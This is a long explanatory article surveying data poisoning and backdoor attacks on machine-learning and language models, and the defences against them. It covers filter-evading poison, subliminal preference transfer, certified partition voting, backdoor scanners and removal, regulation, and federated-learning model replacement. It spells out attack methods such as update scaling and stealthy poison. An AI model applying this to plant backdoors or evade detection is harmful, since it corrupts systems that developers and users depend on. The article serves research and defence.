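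A cryptographic hash is a digital fingerprint that shows whether a file has changed since the hash was recorded. Dataset maintainers adopted hashes after Carlini and colleagues warned them about lapsed domains. A public formula turns a file of any size into a short string, often 256 bits long. Changing one pixel of an image gives a completely different string, and nobody knows a practical way to make a second file with the same string as the first. Anyone who downloads the file can recompute the string and compare it with the recorded one.

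A hash doesn't help if a page was already poisoned when the dataset's compilers first saved it. Someone has to check the original. CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, proposes that the US government evaluate the most important shared datasets and models and offer them from a trusted source. That could work for a few widely used collections, but not for the billions of pages in a web crawl.

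Developers can also cap the share of the data that comes from any one source. A cap helps against attacks that need a large share, but not much against the 250-document backdoor. If a developer accepted at most 50 pages from each website, an attacker would need only five websites. Poisoned comments would be spread over thousands of websites anyway. A strict cap would also throw away good text from large sites such as Wikipedia.

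### Removing outliers

Filters that remove outliers rest on the idea that poison has to look unusual to change what a model learns. In the simplest version, the developer averages the features of all the examples in class $y$ to find the centre, $\mu_y$, and discards the examples with the largest distance

$$s(x, y) = \lVert x - \mu_y \rVert$$

Koh, Steinhardt and Liang (2018), in *Stronger Data Poisoning Attacks Break Data Sanitization Defenses*, tested this filter and four others. One of the others removed examples far from their neighbours, and another removed examples that were fitted badly by a model trained on all the data. The five filters stopped every existing attack they tried. But those attacks were not designed to evade filters, so Koh and colleagues designed three that were, and all three got through. With 3 per cent poisoned data, the error rate of a spam classifier rose from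 3 to 24 per cent, and that of a film review classifier from 12 to 29 per cent.

The attack worked partly by placing the poisoned examples close together. For example, a filter that removes examples too far from their fifth-nearest neighbour will miss six identical poisoned examples, because each has five neighbours at distance zero, however far the group lies from the rest of the data.

Clustering poisoned examples doesn't get them past a filter based on distance from the centre, since a few examples hardly move the centre. To get past such filters, Koh and colleagues used a program to search for the most damaging examples just inside the permitted distance. They sped up the search by first choosing a bad set of parameters and then looking for examples that would lead training there. The resulting poison fits the corrupted model well, so discarding badly fitted examples doesn't remove it.

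These attacks assume that the attacker knows the clean training data, the test data and the training method, but a stranger posting on the web knows much less. Koh and colleagues tested the attacks on linear classifiers, which add up weighted features and are far simpler than language models.

Newer filters examine a neural network's internal representation of each example rather than the raw features. One, called spectral signatures, finds the direction in which the representations vary most and removes the examples furthest along it. Developers can also have a language model read the data and flag anything suspicious. These methods catch crude poison easily. When Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026) tried a language-model judge on a dataset with an odd trigger word, it found every poisoned example.

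The attack in *Phantom Transfer* was much harder to filter. The researchers told one model to love a target, such as Ronald Reagan or the United Kingdom, and had it write short answers to 52,000 everyday prompts. They then removed every answer that mentioned the target or seemed to favour it. The remaining answers looked ordinary, such as "A software intermediary" when asked what an API is. Other models fine-tuned on these answers still came to favour the target.

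The strongest filters had unrealistic advantages. A judge model was given the target and an exact description of how the attack worked, but it flagged at most 5.8 per cent of the examples. In another test, a different model reworded every answer. The table shows how often the fine-tuned models named the target when asked for a favourite, such as a president or country.

| Target | GPT-4.1: no real filter | Informed judge | Rewording | GPT-4.1 mini: no real filter | Informed judge | Rewording |
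|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Catholicism | 64% | 66% | 44% | 66% | 46% | 32% |
| Reagan | 80% | 64% | 60% | 78% | 68% | 24% |
| Stalin | 33% | 22% | 8% | 59% | 55% | 22% |
| United Kingdom | 50% | 56% | 44% | 36% | 32% | 52% |

"No real filter" means removing a random tenth of the examples. Rewording cut the smaller model's rate by half or more for three of the four targets, though it never eliminated the effect. Draganov and colleagues call the reductions marginal, which understates this result. Spectral signatures and three similar methods also failed, but the researchers applied them to representations from a separate model that had never trained on the poison, which gave the methods less evidence of the poisoning to detect.

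The attack also needs far more access than a stranger on the web has. The main experiments used a fine-tuning set that was entirely poisoned. Success depended on the share of poisoned examples rather than their number, whereas Souly and colleagues found the opposite for backdoors. Two thousand poisoned examples among 3,000 clean ones worked as well as 4,000 among 6,000 clean ones. The realistic attacker is therefore a company that sells machine-written training data, and buying from several suppliers should weaken the attack.

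### Splitting the data and taking a vote

If filters can't find all the poison, the developer can try to limit the damage from what gets through. One method, which Cinà and colleagues describe, caps the size of each example's gradient, since poison often needs an unusually large one. Other methods come with a certificate, a proof that no attack below a certain size can change a given answer.

The best-known certified defence comes from Levine and Feizi (2020), in *Deep Partition Aggregation*. It has three steps.

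1. Compute a number from each training item's own content, and use it to assign the item to one of $k$ separate parts.
2. Train one model on each part.
3. Give every new input to all $k$ models and return the answer with the most votes.

Because the assignment depends only on the item itself, adding a poisoned item can't move other items into different parts. The poisoned item affects only one model and can change at most one vote.

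Suppose 100 models vote 70 to 30 that a picture shows a dog rather than a parrot. Each poisoned item can at best turn one "dog" vote into a "parrot" vote, which narrows the gap by two. Twenty items bring the vote to 50–50, so the attacker needs 20 or 21 to overturn the result, depending on how the system breaks ties. In general, with $n_1$ votes for the winner and $n_2$ for the runner-up, the answer is certain to survive

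$$\rho = \left\lfloor \frac{n_1 - n_2 - t}{2} \right\rfloor$$

changes to the training data, where $t$ is 1 if the runner-up would win a tie and 0 otherwise.

The proof assumes that one poisoned item gives the attacker complete control of a model's vote, so it covers every kind of poison, known or unknown. It counts adding or removing an item as one change. Altering an item counts as two, because the altered version may land in a different part and corrupt a second model. Ten altered items could therefore be enough to tie the vote in the example.

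Splitting the data into more parts allows a larger margin, but each model then learns from less data. Levine and Feizi measured the effect on MNIST, a set of 60,000 handwritten digits, and CIFAR-10, a harder set of 50,000 small photographs.

| Dataset | Parts | Accuracy of a single model | Accuracy of the vote | Changes that at least half the test images provably withstand |
|---|---|---|---|---|
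| MNIST | 1,200 | 77.0% | 95.9% | 448 |
| MNIST | 3,000 | 49.5% | 93.4% | 509 |
| CIFAR-10 | 50 | 56.4% | 70.2% | 9 |
| CIFAR-10 | 250 | 35.2% | 55.7% | 5 |
| CIFAR-10 | 1,000 | 23.2% | 44.5% | none |

A model can learn something useful from just 20 digits. Photographs are harder to learn, so beyond a certain point, splitting the training set into more parts makes the vote both less accurate and less secure.

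The results are much better when the attacker can corrupt only the labels, as is the case for a dishonest crowd worker. All the models can then learn general features from the full set of unlabelled pictures and use only the labels in their own part. With 1,000 parts, this method was 89.0 per cent accurate on CIFAR-10, and its predictions for half the test images withstood 392 false labels. *Exact Certification of Neural Networks and Partition Aggregation Ensembles against Label Poisoning* (2026) improves on this for very wide networks. It calculates how many false labels each model can withstand, instead of assuming that one is enough to change the model's prediction, and so gets stronger guarantees from fewer parts.

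### Why voting is expensive for language models

Training many models need not take longer than training one. Wang and Feizi (2023) showed this in *On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks* by making each model narrower as the data was split into more parts. Training 16 small image classifiers took 2.9 hours in total, compared with 5.3 hours for one large classifier. But every image has to be run through all 16, so classifying the test set took about six to eight times as long.

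Language models have a worse problem, because their abilities depend on how much text they learn from. The largest model in Souly and colleagues' experiments had 13 billion parameters and 260 billion training tokens. To guarantee an answer against 250 added documents, that answer has to win by about 500 votes, which takes at least 500 models that all agree. Splitting the training data among 500 models would give each one 520 million tokens. At 20 tokens per parameter, that suits a model of 26 million parameters, which is far too small to be a useful assistant, and a vote among 500 such models wouldn't make up for their size.

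In *Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation*, Ghitu and Wicker (2026) avoid this by splitting only the fine-tuning data. They made 500 copies of a model with about a billion parameters and trained each copy on 100 examples of choosing the right software tool for a request. The copies' vote picked the right tool 67 per cent of the time, compared with 40 per cent for the model before fine-tuning. In the median case, an attacker would have to corrupt at least 249 of the 50,000 examples to make the system choose a different tool.

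The system is slow to answer. Running the 500 copies one after another on a single graphics processor took 150 seconds per answer, compared with 0.3 seconds for one model. Running them side by side would restore the speed but require far more hardware. Fine-tuning only the last three layers made the system about six times faster but lowered its accuracy to 54 per cent.

All 500 voting copies also start from the same pretrained model. If that model learned a backdoor from the web, every copy has it, and the certificate doesn't apply.

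Free text is harder to protect than a choice of tool, because changing one word affects all the words that follow. With 20 models trained on human preferences, plain voting guaranteed only about the first six tokens against one corrupted comparison. Against nine, it guaranteed half a token or less on average. In practice, the vote did better than guaranteed. In one test with 10 per cent of the comparisons poisoned, the attack succeeded 48.9 per cent of the time on a single model and 5.7 per cent on the vote. However, no guarantee covers that much poisoning, and the attack wasn't designed to beat a vote.

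A much less demanding certificate may not be possible. *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* (2022) argues that, if its unproved conjecture is right, partition voting with the most data-efficient learner is within a constant factor of the best possible defence.

### Looking for a backdoor in a finished model

Neural Cleanse, an early detector for image classifiers, searches for the smallest change that makes a model label pictures of one class as another. Making a clean model label dogs as parrots requires altering pixels all over the picture, but if the model is backdoored, adding a small yellow sticker may be enough, and the search then reveals the trigger. Cinà and colleagues note that an attacker who knows about this detector can defeat it by also including some correctly labelled pictures with the sticker in the training data.

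A language model's trigger could be any phrase, so it's impossible to try them all. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) describes a scanner that extracts candidate triggers from the model. When given only the special tokens that normally mark out a conversation, a backdoored model tended to repeat pieces of its poisoned training data, sometimes including the trigger. The scanner collects these pieces, picks out suspicious phrases and tests each one. A real trigger draws the model's attention away from the rest of the prompt and makes its output unusually predictable.

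*Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) reports that the scanner found 36 of 41 models poisoned with fixed-output backdoors and raised no false alarms on 13 clean models. With so few clean models, the actual false-alarm rate could still be as high as 20 per cent. The largest model tested had 14 billion parameters. Microsoft says that the scanner needs the model's files and has more trouble with backdoors whose output varies, such as one that makes a model write insecure code. An attacker who wants to do real damage would probably choose that kind.

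Microsoft also found that backdoors are "fuzzy", meaning that part of the trigger is often enough to set them off. This makes triggers easier to find, but it may not be true of all backdoors. When Souly and colleagues gave their poisoned models phrases that resembled the trigger, the models mostly behaved normally. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) describes a method that found phrases such as "you are now deployed" for a model whose trigger was the word "DEPLOYMENT" between two vertical bars. None of those phrases set off the backdoor, but they would have given an investigator a good clue.

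Other detectors look at a model's internal activity. *LLM Forensics* (2026) reports that internal features could distinguish prompts with a trigger from those without one almost perfectly in models of 1 and 8 billion parameters. But the researchers already knew the triggers, and a defender usually doesn't. A defender might look for unusual activity instead, but *Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits* (2026) suggests there may be little to find, because triggers that switched a model's language used parts of the network that normally handle that language.

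### Removing a backdoor

Ordinary safety training does not reliably remove backdoors. In 2024 Anthropic planted backdoors in its own models, and they survived several standard kinds of safety training. Training the model to do the opposite of the backdoor behaviour works better, but the defender has to know what the backdoor does.

Huang, Puri and colleagues (2026) tested a way round this in *Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents*. The defender plants a second backdoor with a known trigger, then trains the model to ignore that trigger, hoping to remove the unknown backdoor too. In 115 experiments on an 8-billion-parameter agent, planting the second backdoor removed about 56 per cent of the originals. In some of the other cases, the old trigger set off the new backdoor's action instead. After the model was trained to ignore the new trigger, the original attack worked less than 5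 per cent of the time in 35 of 40 runs.

Attackers can make removal harder by planting several backdoors. When a model had two to four, the first step removed only about 36 per cent of them, although the full procedure removed 19 of 21. Signs of the original trigger also remained in the model's inner layers after its behaviour had returned to normal. The results are promising, but they come from one small model, and the backdoors were not designed to resist the procedure. Huang and colleagues cite other recent work on backdoors designed to survive repeated fine-tuning.

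Backdoor removal methods can also damage the model, and Xu, Xu and Zhu (2026) show in *TARE* that a standard benchmark for image classifiers has mismeasured this damage. They applied eight removal methods to models with no working backdoor. Seven reduced accuracy, by between 0.13 and 5.70 percentage points, and the eighth usually ruined the model. So a drop in accuracy after applying a removal method doesn't necessarily result from removing a backdoor.

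They also found a configuration error that made some methods appear to improve model performance. For three of the benchmark's sixteen attacks, the learning rate was supposed to fall for the first time after 100 passes through the data, but training stopped at 100. This left the models undertrained, so almost any further training improved them. Correcting the schedule for one attack turned an average gain of 1.84 points on models with no backdoor into a loss of 0.78.

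A developer who has traced the poisoned examples can delete them and retrain from scratch. This works if all of them were found, but it is very expensive for a large model. Researchers have developed "unlearning" methods, which adjust the trained model and are meant to remove the examples' influence. Martin Pawelczyk and colleagues reported at a 2025 conference that the practical methods they tested failed to remove several kinds of poisoning, even with a generous computing budget. Partition voting makes deletion much easier, because only the models trained on the affected parts need retraining.

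### What governments require

The EU's AI Act is the main law that mentions poisoning by name. Article 15 requires high-risk AI systems to have, "where appropriate", measures to prevent, detect and respond to the poisoning of training data and pretrained components. High-risk systems include those that screen job applicants or assess people's credit. The duty applies to the provider, the company that puts the system on the market, not to the people who contribute data. The article doesn't specify which defences to use or how well they have to work.

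The Act as passed in 2024 applied this duty from August 2026 to systems for listed uses such as hiring, and from August 2027 to systems built into regulated products such as medical devices. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing these dates to as late as December 2027 and August 2028. If the dates are postponed, the duty doesn't yet apply to anyone.

Developers of general-purpose models, including the large language models behind chatbots, have had separate legal duties since August 2025. For models already on the market by then, developers have until August 2027 to comply. They generally have to document where their training data came from and how they selected it. Developers of the most powerful models also have to assess serious risks and maintain adequate cybersecurity. The rules don't mention data poisoning by name.

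The US standards agency's 2025 catalogue of attacks, by Vassilev and colleagues, is voluntary guidance. It gives companies a common vocabulary and describes known defences and their weaknesses.

In May 2025 the US National Security Agency, the FBI, the cybersecurity agency CISA and their counterparts in Australia, New Zealand and the United Kingdom published joint guidance on AI data security. It recommends tracking provenance, checking hashes, using digital signatures to show who approved each version of a dataset, and looking for anomalies before training. It also covers the lapsed-domain and Wikipedia attacks. The guidance is mainly for government bodies, defence contractors and operators of critical infrastructure, who don't have to follow it unless a contract or another rule requires it.

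## What can a participant in federated learning do to the shared model?

Nearly all methods for screening training data need access to that data, but in federated learning the server receives only the updates. The standard procedure doesn't check that an update was computed from any data, so an attacker who controls a phone's software can send any numbers they choose. That is why the owner of phone C could lower the film's predicted score to −10 with a false update, but only to 1.9 with false scores.

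Controlling the phone's software also lets the attacker test a malicious update before sending it, because the phone receives the current shared model each time the server selects it. The attacker can train for longer than honest participants do, use a different learning rate, and change tactics between rounds.

### Replacing the shared model

The best-known attack of this kind is model replacement, which Bagdasaryan, Veit and colleagues (2018) introduced in *How To Backdoor Federated Learning*. The attacker trains the current shared model on a mixture of ordinary and backdoored examples, so that it still does its normal job well but also contains the backdoor. Averaging would almost erase the backdoor, so the attacker scales up the changes to the model before submitting it.

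Suppose ten equal contributors train a model with one parameter. Its current value is 1, and the attacker wants it to be 3. If the attacker submits 3 and the other nine send no change, the average is only 1.2. To get an average of 3, the attacker has to submit a value $s$ for which

$$\frac{9 \times 1 + s}{10} = 3$$

so $s = 21$. The same calculation works for every parameter of a large model at once. With $K$ equal contributors, current parameters $w_t$ and a target model $x$, the attacker $a$ needs to submit

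$$w^a = w_t + K(x - w_t) - \sum_{k \neq a} (w^k - w_t)$$

The last term is the total change from the honest contributors, which the attacker doesn't know. Late in training their changes are small and mostly cancel out, so the attacker can ignore that term and send $w_t + K(x - w_t)$. If the other nine contributors each moved from 1 to 1.1, the shared value would be 3.09 instead of 3.

The attacker may not know $K$ either, and the server may apply its own learning rate, which scales every round's change. Bagdasaryan and colleagues point out that an attacker can increase the multiplier a little each round and observe how well the backdoor works. In their experiments the full multiplier was 100, but smaller ones also worked well.

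### What one attacker achieved

Bagdasaryan and colleagues first tested the attack on CIFAR-10, split among 100 simulated contributors, with ten taking part in each round. The attacker wanted the model to label certain cars as birds: green cars, cars with racing stripes, or cars in front of a striped wall. In a second test, 83,293 Reddit users trained a model to predict the next word, with 100 users in each round. The attacker wanted the model to finish certain sentences with a chosen word, such as "pasta from Astoria is" with "delicious".

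One attacker taking part in one round was enough to plant a backdoor. Right afterwards, the backdoor worked almost every time in both tests, and the models did their ordinary jobs as well as before. The attacker could also plant ten sentences in the word model at once, and each worked at least 90 per cent of the time. By contrast, a single contributor who only poisoned their data for one round failed to plant the backdoor.

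The backdoors then faded as honest contributors kept training the model. The striped-wall backdoor lasted longer than the green-car one, perhaps because the honest contributors' pictures had more in common with the green cars. In the word model, backdoors planted in the earliest rounds soon disappeared, while those planted after the first 1,000 of 10,000 rounds tended to last.

An attacker who controls several contributors gets more chances to renew the backdoor. On CIFAR-10, controlling 1 per cent of the contributors worked as well as poisoning the data of 20 per cent. In the word model, controlling eight users, or 0.01 per cent, gave an average success rate of 50 per cent over 100 rounds. Matching that with poisoned data would take 400 users, 50 times as many, according to the introduction of Bagdasaryan and colleagues' paper, but 2.5 per cent of users, or about 2,000, according to its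 results.

In *Analyzing Federated Learning through an Adversarial Lens* (2018), Bhagoji, Chakraborty and colleagues gave their attacker the narrower goal of making the model classify one particular picture of a sandal as a sneaker. Ten contributors, one of them malicious, took part in every round of training on Fashion-MNIST, a set of pictures of clothes and shoes. The attacker trained on the mislabelled sandal and multiplied the resulting change to the model by ten. By the fourth round the shared model was 99 per cent confident that the sandal was a sneaker, and it still learned to classify other pictures well.

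Adding 1,000 mislabelled copies of the sandal to the attacker's data had no such effect, although about 50 poisoned examples can be enough for this kind of attack when a developer trains on data in one place. In the federated test, averaging shrank the attacker's contribution, and an attacker who couldn't control the update had no way to scale it back up.

A server checking individual updates could have caught the plain attack in every round, because the attacker's model did badly on ordinary pictures and its update differed statistically from the others. Bhagoji and colleagues therefore designed a stealthier version that alternates between two steps. It trains on the mislabelled sandal, then on ordinary pictures while keeping its update close to the honest contributors' average update from the previous round. The attacker can work out that average from the change in the shared model. The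 attacker can also use the average to predict the others' next updates, which made both versions of the attack faster.

| Round | Plain attack | Plain attack with prediction | Stealthy attack | Stealthy attack with prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 63% | 82% | 17% | 47% |
| 3 | 93% | 98% | 34% | 89% |
| 4 | 99% | 100% | 88% | 100% |

The figures are the shared model's confidence in the wrong answer. Stealth cost the attacker a round or two.

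Bhagoji and colleagues say that replacing the whole model, as Bagdasaryan's group does, doesn't work until training has nearly finished. Bagdasaryan and colleagues reply that if the attacker boosts only the malicious part, as Bhagoji's group does, the backdoor fades from the model unless the attacker takes part in every round. Both criticisms are plausible, and they suggest that the better method depends on how often the server selects the attacker. On a phone network, where most devices take part only once, replacement is the more worrying method.

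### Secure aggregation hides the attacker too

The server often can't inspect individual updates, because secure aggregation gives it only their total. Without secure aggregation, the server could sometimes reconstruct a training example from a single update.

The usual method uses random numbers that cancel out. Each pair of phones shares a secret random number, which one phone adds to its update and the other subtracts. Suppose phones A, B and C have updates of 0.2, −0.1 and 20, and C belongs to the attacker. A and B share the number 37, A and C share 12, and B and C share 55.

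| Phone | True change | Masks | What the server receives |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.2 | +37 +12 | 49.2 |
| B | −0.1 | −37 +55 | 17.9 |
| C | 20 | −12 −55 | −47 |
| Total | 20.1 | 0 | 20.1 |

The total is correct, but the server can't tell that C sent the large change. (In a real system the numbers wrap round at a fixed maximum, like the hours on a clock, so that each masked update looks completely random. Extra steps deal with phones that drop out.)

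The server can still examine the total, but model replacement is hard to see there. An attacker's change of 20 would stand out next to changes of 0.2, but averaging it with nine others reduces it to a change of 2, which is what the attacker needs to reach the target. If the target model is close to the current one and equally accurate, the round may look normal. Even if the developer later notices a problem and restores an earlier version of the model, they can't tell which phone to exclude.

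The British and American governments ran into this conflict when they held a joint competition for privacy-preserving federated learning. In *Data Pipeline Challenges of Privacy-Preserving Federated Learning* (2024), the UK's Responsible Technology Adoption Unit and its American partner, NIST, interviewed some of the winners. Xiaowei Huang and Yi Dong of the University of Liverpool said that the privacy protections make it hard to tell a malicious update from a poor one. They added that the server has no benchmark for judging contributors, because the contributors' data differ and nobody knows what the pooled data look like. Another winner, Sikha Pentyala of the University of Washington Tacoma, pointed out that data scientists normally spend much of their time cleaning data, which they can't do if they aren't allowed to see the data.

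The competition mostly avoided the problem. The organisers gave contributors clean data, spread evenly among them in an agreed format, and didn't require entries to withstand poisoned data or contributors who broke the rules. The winning systems therefore provide little evidence about whether a system can be both private and secure against sabotage.

The two agencies expect the problem to be partly solved by input validation, in which the server checks an update without seeing it. A phone might attach a cryptographic proof that its update is below a certain size. That would catch the change of 20 in the example but not a small update that pushes the model in a harmful direction, so the server would still need a good rule for what to accept. In 2024 the agencies said that much of this research had not yet reached the software libraries that developers use.

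### Can poisoned data do the same damage?

These experiments seem to confirm the conjecture that model poisoning is strictly stronger than data poisoning. Farhadkhani, Guerraoui and colleagues (2022) prove the opposite for some systems in *An Equivalence Between Data Poisoning and Byzantine Gradient Attacks*. They study personalised federated learning, in which each user $k$ has a personal model $\theta_k$ and the shared model $\rho$ stays as close as possible to all of them. One version of it minimises

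$$\sum_k L_k(\theta_k, D_k) + \lambda \sum_k \lVert \rho - \theta_k \rVert^2$$

where $L_k$ measures how badly a personal model fits that user's data $D_k$, and $\lambda$ sets how strongly the personal and shared models pull on each other. Each phone sends the server the gradient of its own part of the second sum.

Suppose an attacker sends false gradients that settle at a fixed value $g$ and hold the shared model at a target $x$. A phone whose personal model stayed at $x - g/(2\lambda)$ would send the same gradient while following the rules. The attacker therefore only needs data that trains the phone's personal model to that point. If the system lets every user who supplies enough data get the personal model they want, the attacker can produce this data by labelling examples with a model at that point.

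In the example with ten contributors, suppose the nine honest users have so much data that their personal models stay at 1. The attacker's personal model then has to be at 21 to hold the shared model at 3. This is the same number as in model replacement, but the attacker now reaches it by supplying data.

The proof needs several assumptions:

- The loss is convex, which means roughly that it has a single valley and no separate dips where training can get stuck.
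- The learning rate is constant.
- The false gradients settle down instead of changing for ever.
- Any user with enough data can get the personal model they want, whatever the other users do.

Farhadkhani and colleagues prove that the last assumption holds for linear and logistic regression, two simple kinds of model. It fails in the film example because scores cannot go above 10, so no set of scores could bring the attacker's personal model to 21. The shared model could not go above 1.9.

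The result also fails for deep neural networks. Swapping two neurons changes the parameters but not what the network does, so a user has no single preferred set of parameters for training to recover. The result still covers the last layer if the other layers are fixed and the attacker can find inputs that produce the right signals in that layer.

Where the result applies, the attacker may need little data. In linear regression a single example is enough, but its input has to grow in proportion to the number of users and its label in proportion to the square of that number, so a simple check could catch it. In an experiment on MNIST, the attacker tried to make the model read every 0 as 1, every 1 as 2, and so on. The attack was effective with 2,000 poisoned images against 60,000 honest ones. A person would have noticed that the poisoned images were computer-generated noise rather than handwritten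 digits, but nobody inspects the training data in federated learning.

The theorem is consistent with the sandal and green-car results. It describes where training ends up if the attacker can supply unlimited data and wait, whereas model replacement succeeds in one round. The theorem also doesn't cover neural networks trained with ordinary averaging, which Bagdasaryan and Bhagoji attacked.

### Turning a false gradient into pictures

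In *Inverting Gradient Attacks Makes Powerful Data Poisoning*, Bouaziz, El-Mhamdi and Usunier (2024) tested whether data could do the same damage to neural networks. They borrowed a technique called gradient inversion from attacks on privacy, in which an attacker intercepts a gradient and searches for the training picture that would have produced it. They instead start with a malicious gradient and search for pictures that would produce something close to it.

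There may be no picture that produces exactly the desired gradient. A CIFAR-10 picture consists of only 3,072 numbers, while a network usually has far more parameters, so most possible gradients don't correspond to any picture. In that case, the search returns the nearest gradient it can find.

The researchers added such pictures to every batch while training a small image classifier. When poison made up 1 per cent of the batch and the training used plain gradient steps, three of four runs broke down completely. Earlier poisoned data had only slightly reduced a neural network's accuracy, so this was the first time that data alone had made one useless. The most effective malicious gradient was designed to differ only slightly from the honest ones. The other two kinds they tried, also at 1 per cent, at most slowed training.

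The attack also failed to break training with Adam, a popular method that rescales each step, but it did slow training. Without poison, the model reached its best accuracy of 67.1 per cent after four passes through the data. With 20 per cent poison, it took up to 34 passes to reach 61.2 per cent. Sending malicious gradients directly was much more effective, and at 1 per cent it reduced the model to random guessing with both Adam and plain steps.

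Bouaziz and colleagues let the attacker see the model's exact parameters and make new poison for every training step. Someone posting pictures on the web can do neither, and a phone in a federated system receives the parameters only when the server selects it. So in neural networks, poisoned data can sometimes do as much harm as false updates, but less reliably, and only if the attacker can keep adjusting the data. An attacker with that much access to a phone would usually do better to falsify the update.

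### How many phones could an attacker control?

These attacks may matter little if hardly any contributors are malicious, as Shejwalkar, Houmansadr and colleagues (2021), two of whom worked at Google, argue in *Back to the Drawing Board*. Earlier studies of attacks and defences assumed that attackers controlled 20 to 50 per cent of the contributors. Gboard has about a billion installations, so an attacker would have to control about 250 million phones to reach 25 per cent.

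Shejwalkar and colleagues argue that an attacker could realistically poison the data on up to 0.1 per cent of phones, but could falsify the updates of at most 0.01 per cent, because that requires breaking into each phone's software. For Gboard, 0.01 per cent is 100,000 phones. Buying them at the $25 each that Shejwalkar and colleagues suggest would cost $2.5 million. The attacker would then have to evade Google's security checks and pay engineers to keep up with changes to the app. Anyone who controlled that many phones could make money more easily from bank fraud or ransomware.

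The server also selects only a small fraction of the phones in each round. The study's largest test, on handwritten characters, had 34,000 simulated contributors and used 50 per round. If 0.01 per cent of them were malicious, only about one round in 200 would include an attacker. All the attacks were meant to make the model worse in general. The study's introduction gives these results for plain averaging.

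| Task | Contributors | Chosen per round | Accuracy without attack | 0.1% supply bad data | 0.01% send bad updates |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten characters | 34,000 | 50 | 83.4% | 81.4% | 73.4% |
| CIFAR-10 photographs | 1,000 | 25 | 86.6% | 85.1% | 82.9% |
| Shopping records | 5,000 | 25 | 85.4% | 85.3% | 76.4% |

Shejwalkar and colleagues conclude that federated learning is "highly robust in practice", even with plain averaging. Their evidence is good for attacks that use poisoned data. The attackers in these tests each had tens of thousands of poisoned examples, while an honest contributor to the first two tasks had a few dozen. With more realistic amounts, the damage was usually negligible, so limiting how much data each phone may use is a simple and effective defence.

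The evidence on false updates is weaker. A loss of ten percentage points is large; elsewhere in the study, Shejwalkar and colleagues call even a drop from 85 per cent to between 78 and 82 per cent significant for a real product. But a later section reports losses on handwritten characters of about 2 points for false updates and 5 for bad data, which doesn't match the introduction. In the two smaller tests, 0.01 per cent comes to less than one contributor, so it is unclear what those results represent.

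The way they measured accuracy also favours plain averaging. They used the highest accuracy the model reached in any round, even though, as they acknowledge, a single false update stops all further learning. In the test with handwritten characters, the first attacker would appear after about 200 of the 500 rounds on average. The results therefore largely show how accurate the model was before the attack, and a developer could recover that accuracy only by noticing the damage and going back to the earlier version.

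Random selection also doesn't protect a system that uses many phones in each round. If 0.01 per cent of the phones are malicious and 5,000 take part in each round, about two rounds in five will include at least one malicious phone. In tests by Shejwalkar and colleagues, false updates did more damage to a plain average when more contributors were chosen per round.

Their case is much stronger when the server limits the size of each update. With this simple precaution, no attack by a realistic share of participants lowered accuracy by more than about one percentage point. In his doctoral thesis, *Quantifying and Enhancing the Security of Federated Learning* (2023), Shejwalkar concluded that many of the powerful attackers in the literature, and the elaborate defences against them, are "of little use in practice".

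### Hospitals, fake accounts and backdoors

Training among hospitals or banks is different, because with ten contributors a single attacker has a tenth of the influence. Shejwalkar and colleagues consider false updates unlikely there because contracts bind the participants, professionals maintain their software, and an attacker would risk prosecution. They also say that an intruder would have to stay inside an organisation's systems for a long time, which ordinary data thieves don't do. That argument is reasonable for attacks meant to ruin a model, but Bagdasaryan and colleagues needed only one round to plant a backdoor. For hospitals, the case for doubting the threat therefore depends on trust in the participants and their security, since averaging the updates gives little protection.

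Shejwalkar and colleagues also assume that the operator has already blocked Sybil attacks. Farhadkhani and colleagues are less confident of this, noting that Facebook removed around 6 billion fake accounts in 2019. A fake account costs far less than a phone that passes Google's security checks, so the realistic share of attackers depends heavily on what a system accepts as a contributor.

Shejwalkar and colleagues didn't test backdoors, which is the biggest gap in the sceptical case. They acknowledge in an appendix that simple mislabelled data can plant a backdoor even in systems with modern defences. In the Reddit experiment, eight users kept a backdoor working half the time. They made up 0.01 per cent of all users, the share that Shejwalkar and colleagues consider realistic. However, that experiment used plain averaging, and a limit on the size of updates would have made the attack harder.

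Researchers still disagree about how much a participant can do to the shared model in practice. *Mitigating Backdoor Attacks in Federated Learning Using PPA and MiniMax Game Theory* (2026) calls model replacement highly effective but less realistic in practice, and notes that a lone attacker's backdoor may fade over later rounds. Raj P V and colleagues still describe federated learning as vulnerable. They also say that studies use such different datasets, attacks and measures that it is hard to tell which results apply to real systems.

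Some theorists have asked instead whether preparing for the worst case has a cost. If attackers can only poison data, a defence against arbitrary updates might be needlessly strict and produce a worse model. In *On the Relevance of Byzantine Robust Optimization Against Data Poisoning*, Farhadkhani, Guerraoui and colleagues (2024) prove that for a broad class of losses it isn't. If $f$ of $n$ contributors are corrupt, and fewer than half are, then even when the attackers can only poison data, no method of the usual gradient-based kind can guarantee an error smaller than about

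$$\frac{f}{n} \cdot \frac{\zeta^2}{\mu}$$

Here $\zeta^2$ measures how much the honest contributors' gradients differ, and $\mu$ measures how steeply the loss rises away from its minimum. A known defence against arbitrary updates achieves the same error, up to a constant factor. The proof covers some non-convex losses, but not deep networks in general.

This counters the complaint that such defences are excessive, but it isn't evidence that the danger is large. The unavoidable error is proportional to the share of attackers, so the error with 0.01 per cent attackers is 2,000 times smaller than with 20 per cent. The guarantee also holds only if the server uses the defence instead of a plain average.

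## Can a robust averaging rule neutralise malicious updates?

A plain average fails because one extreme value can shift it by any amount. If nine contributors send an update of 1 and a tenth sends 1,000, the average is 100.9. The median, the middle value in sorted order, is still 1.

Giving contributors different weights doesn't protect the server. Blanchard, El Mhamdi and colleagues (2017) proved in *Byzantine-Tolerant Machine Learning* that one attacker can make any weighted sum of the updates equal any value, as long as the attacker's own weight isn't zero. The attacker cancels the other updates and scales up its own, as in model replacement. The server instead needs a robust aggregation rule, which ignores or shrinks updates that look wrong.

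### An early filter

In *AUROR*, Shen, Tople and Saxena (2016) built one of the first such defences for neural networks. In their main test, 30 simulated users shared the MNIST digits. The malicious users filled their datasets with copies of one digit labelled as another. When 30 per cent of users did this, the shared model misclassified the chosen digit 96 per cent of the time on average.

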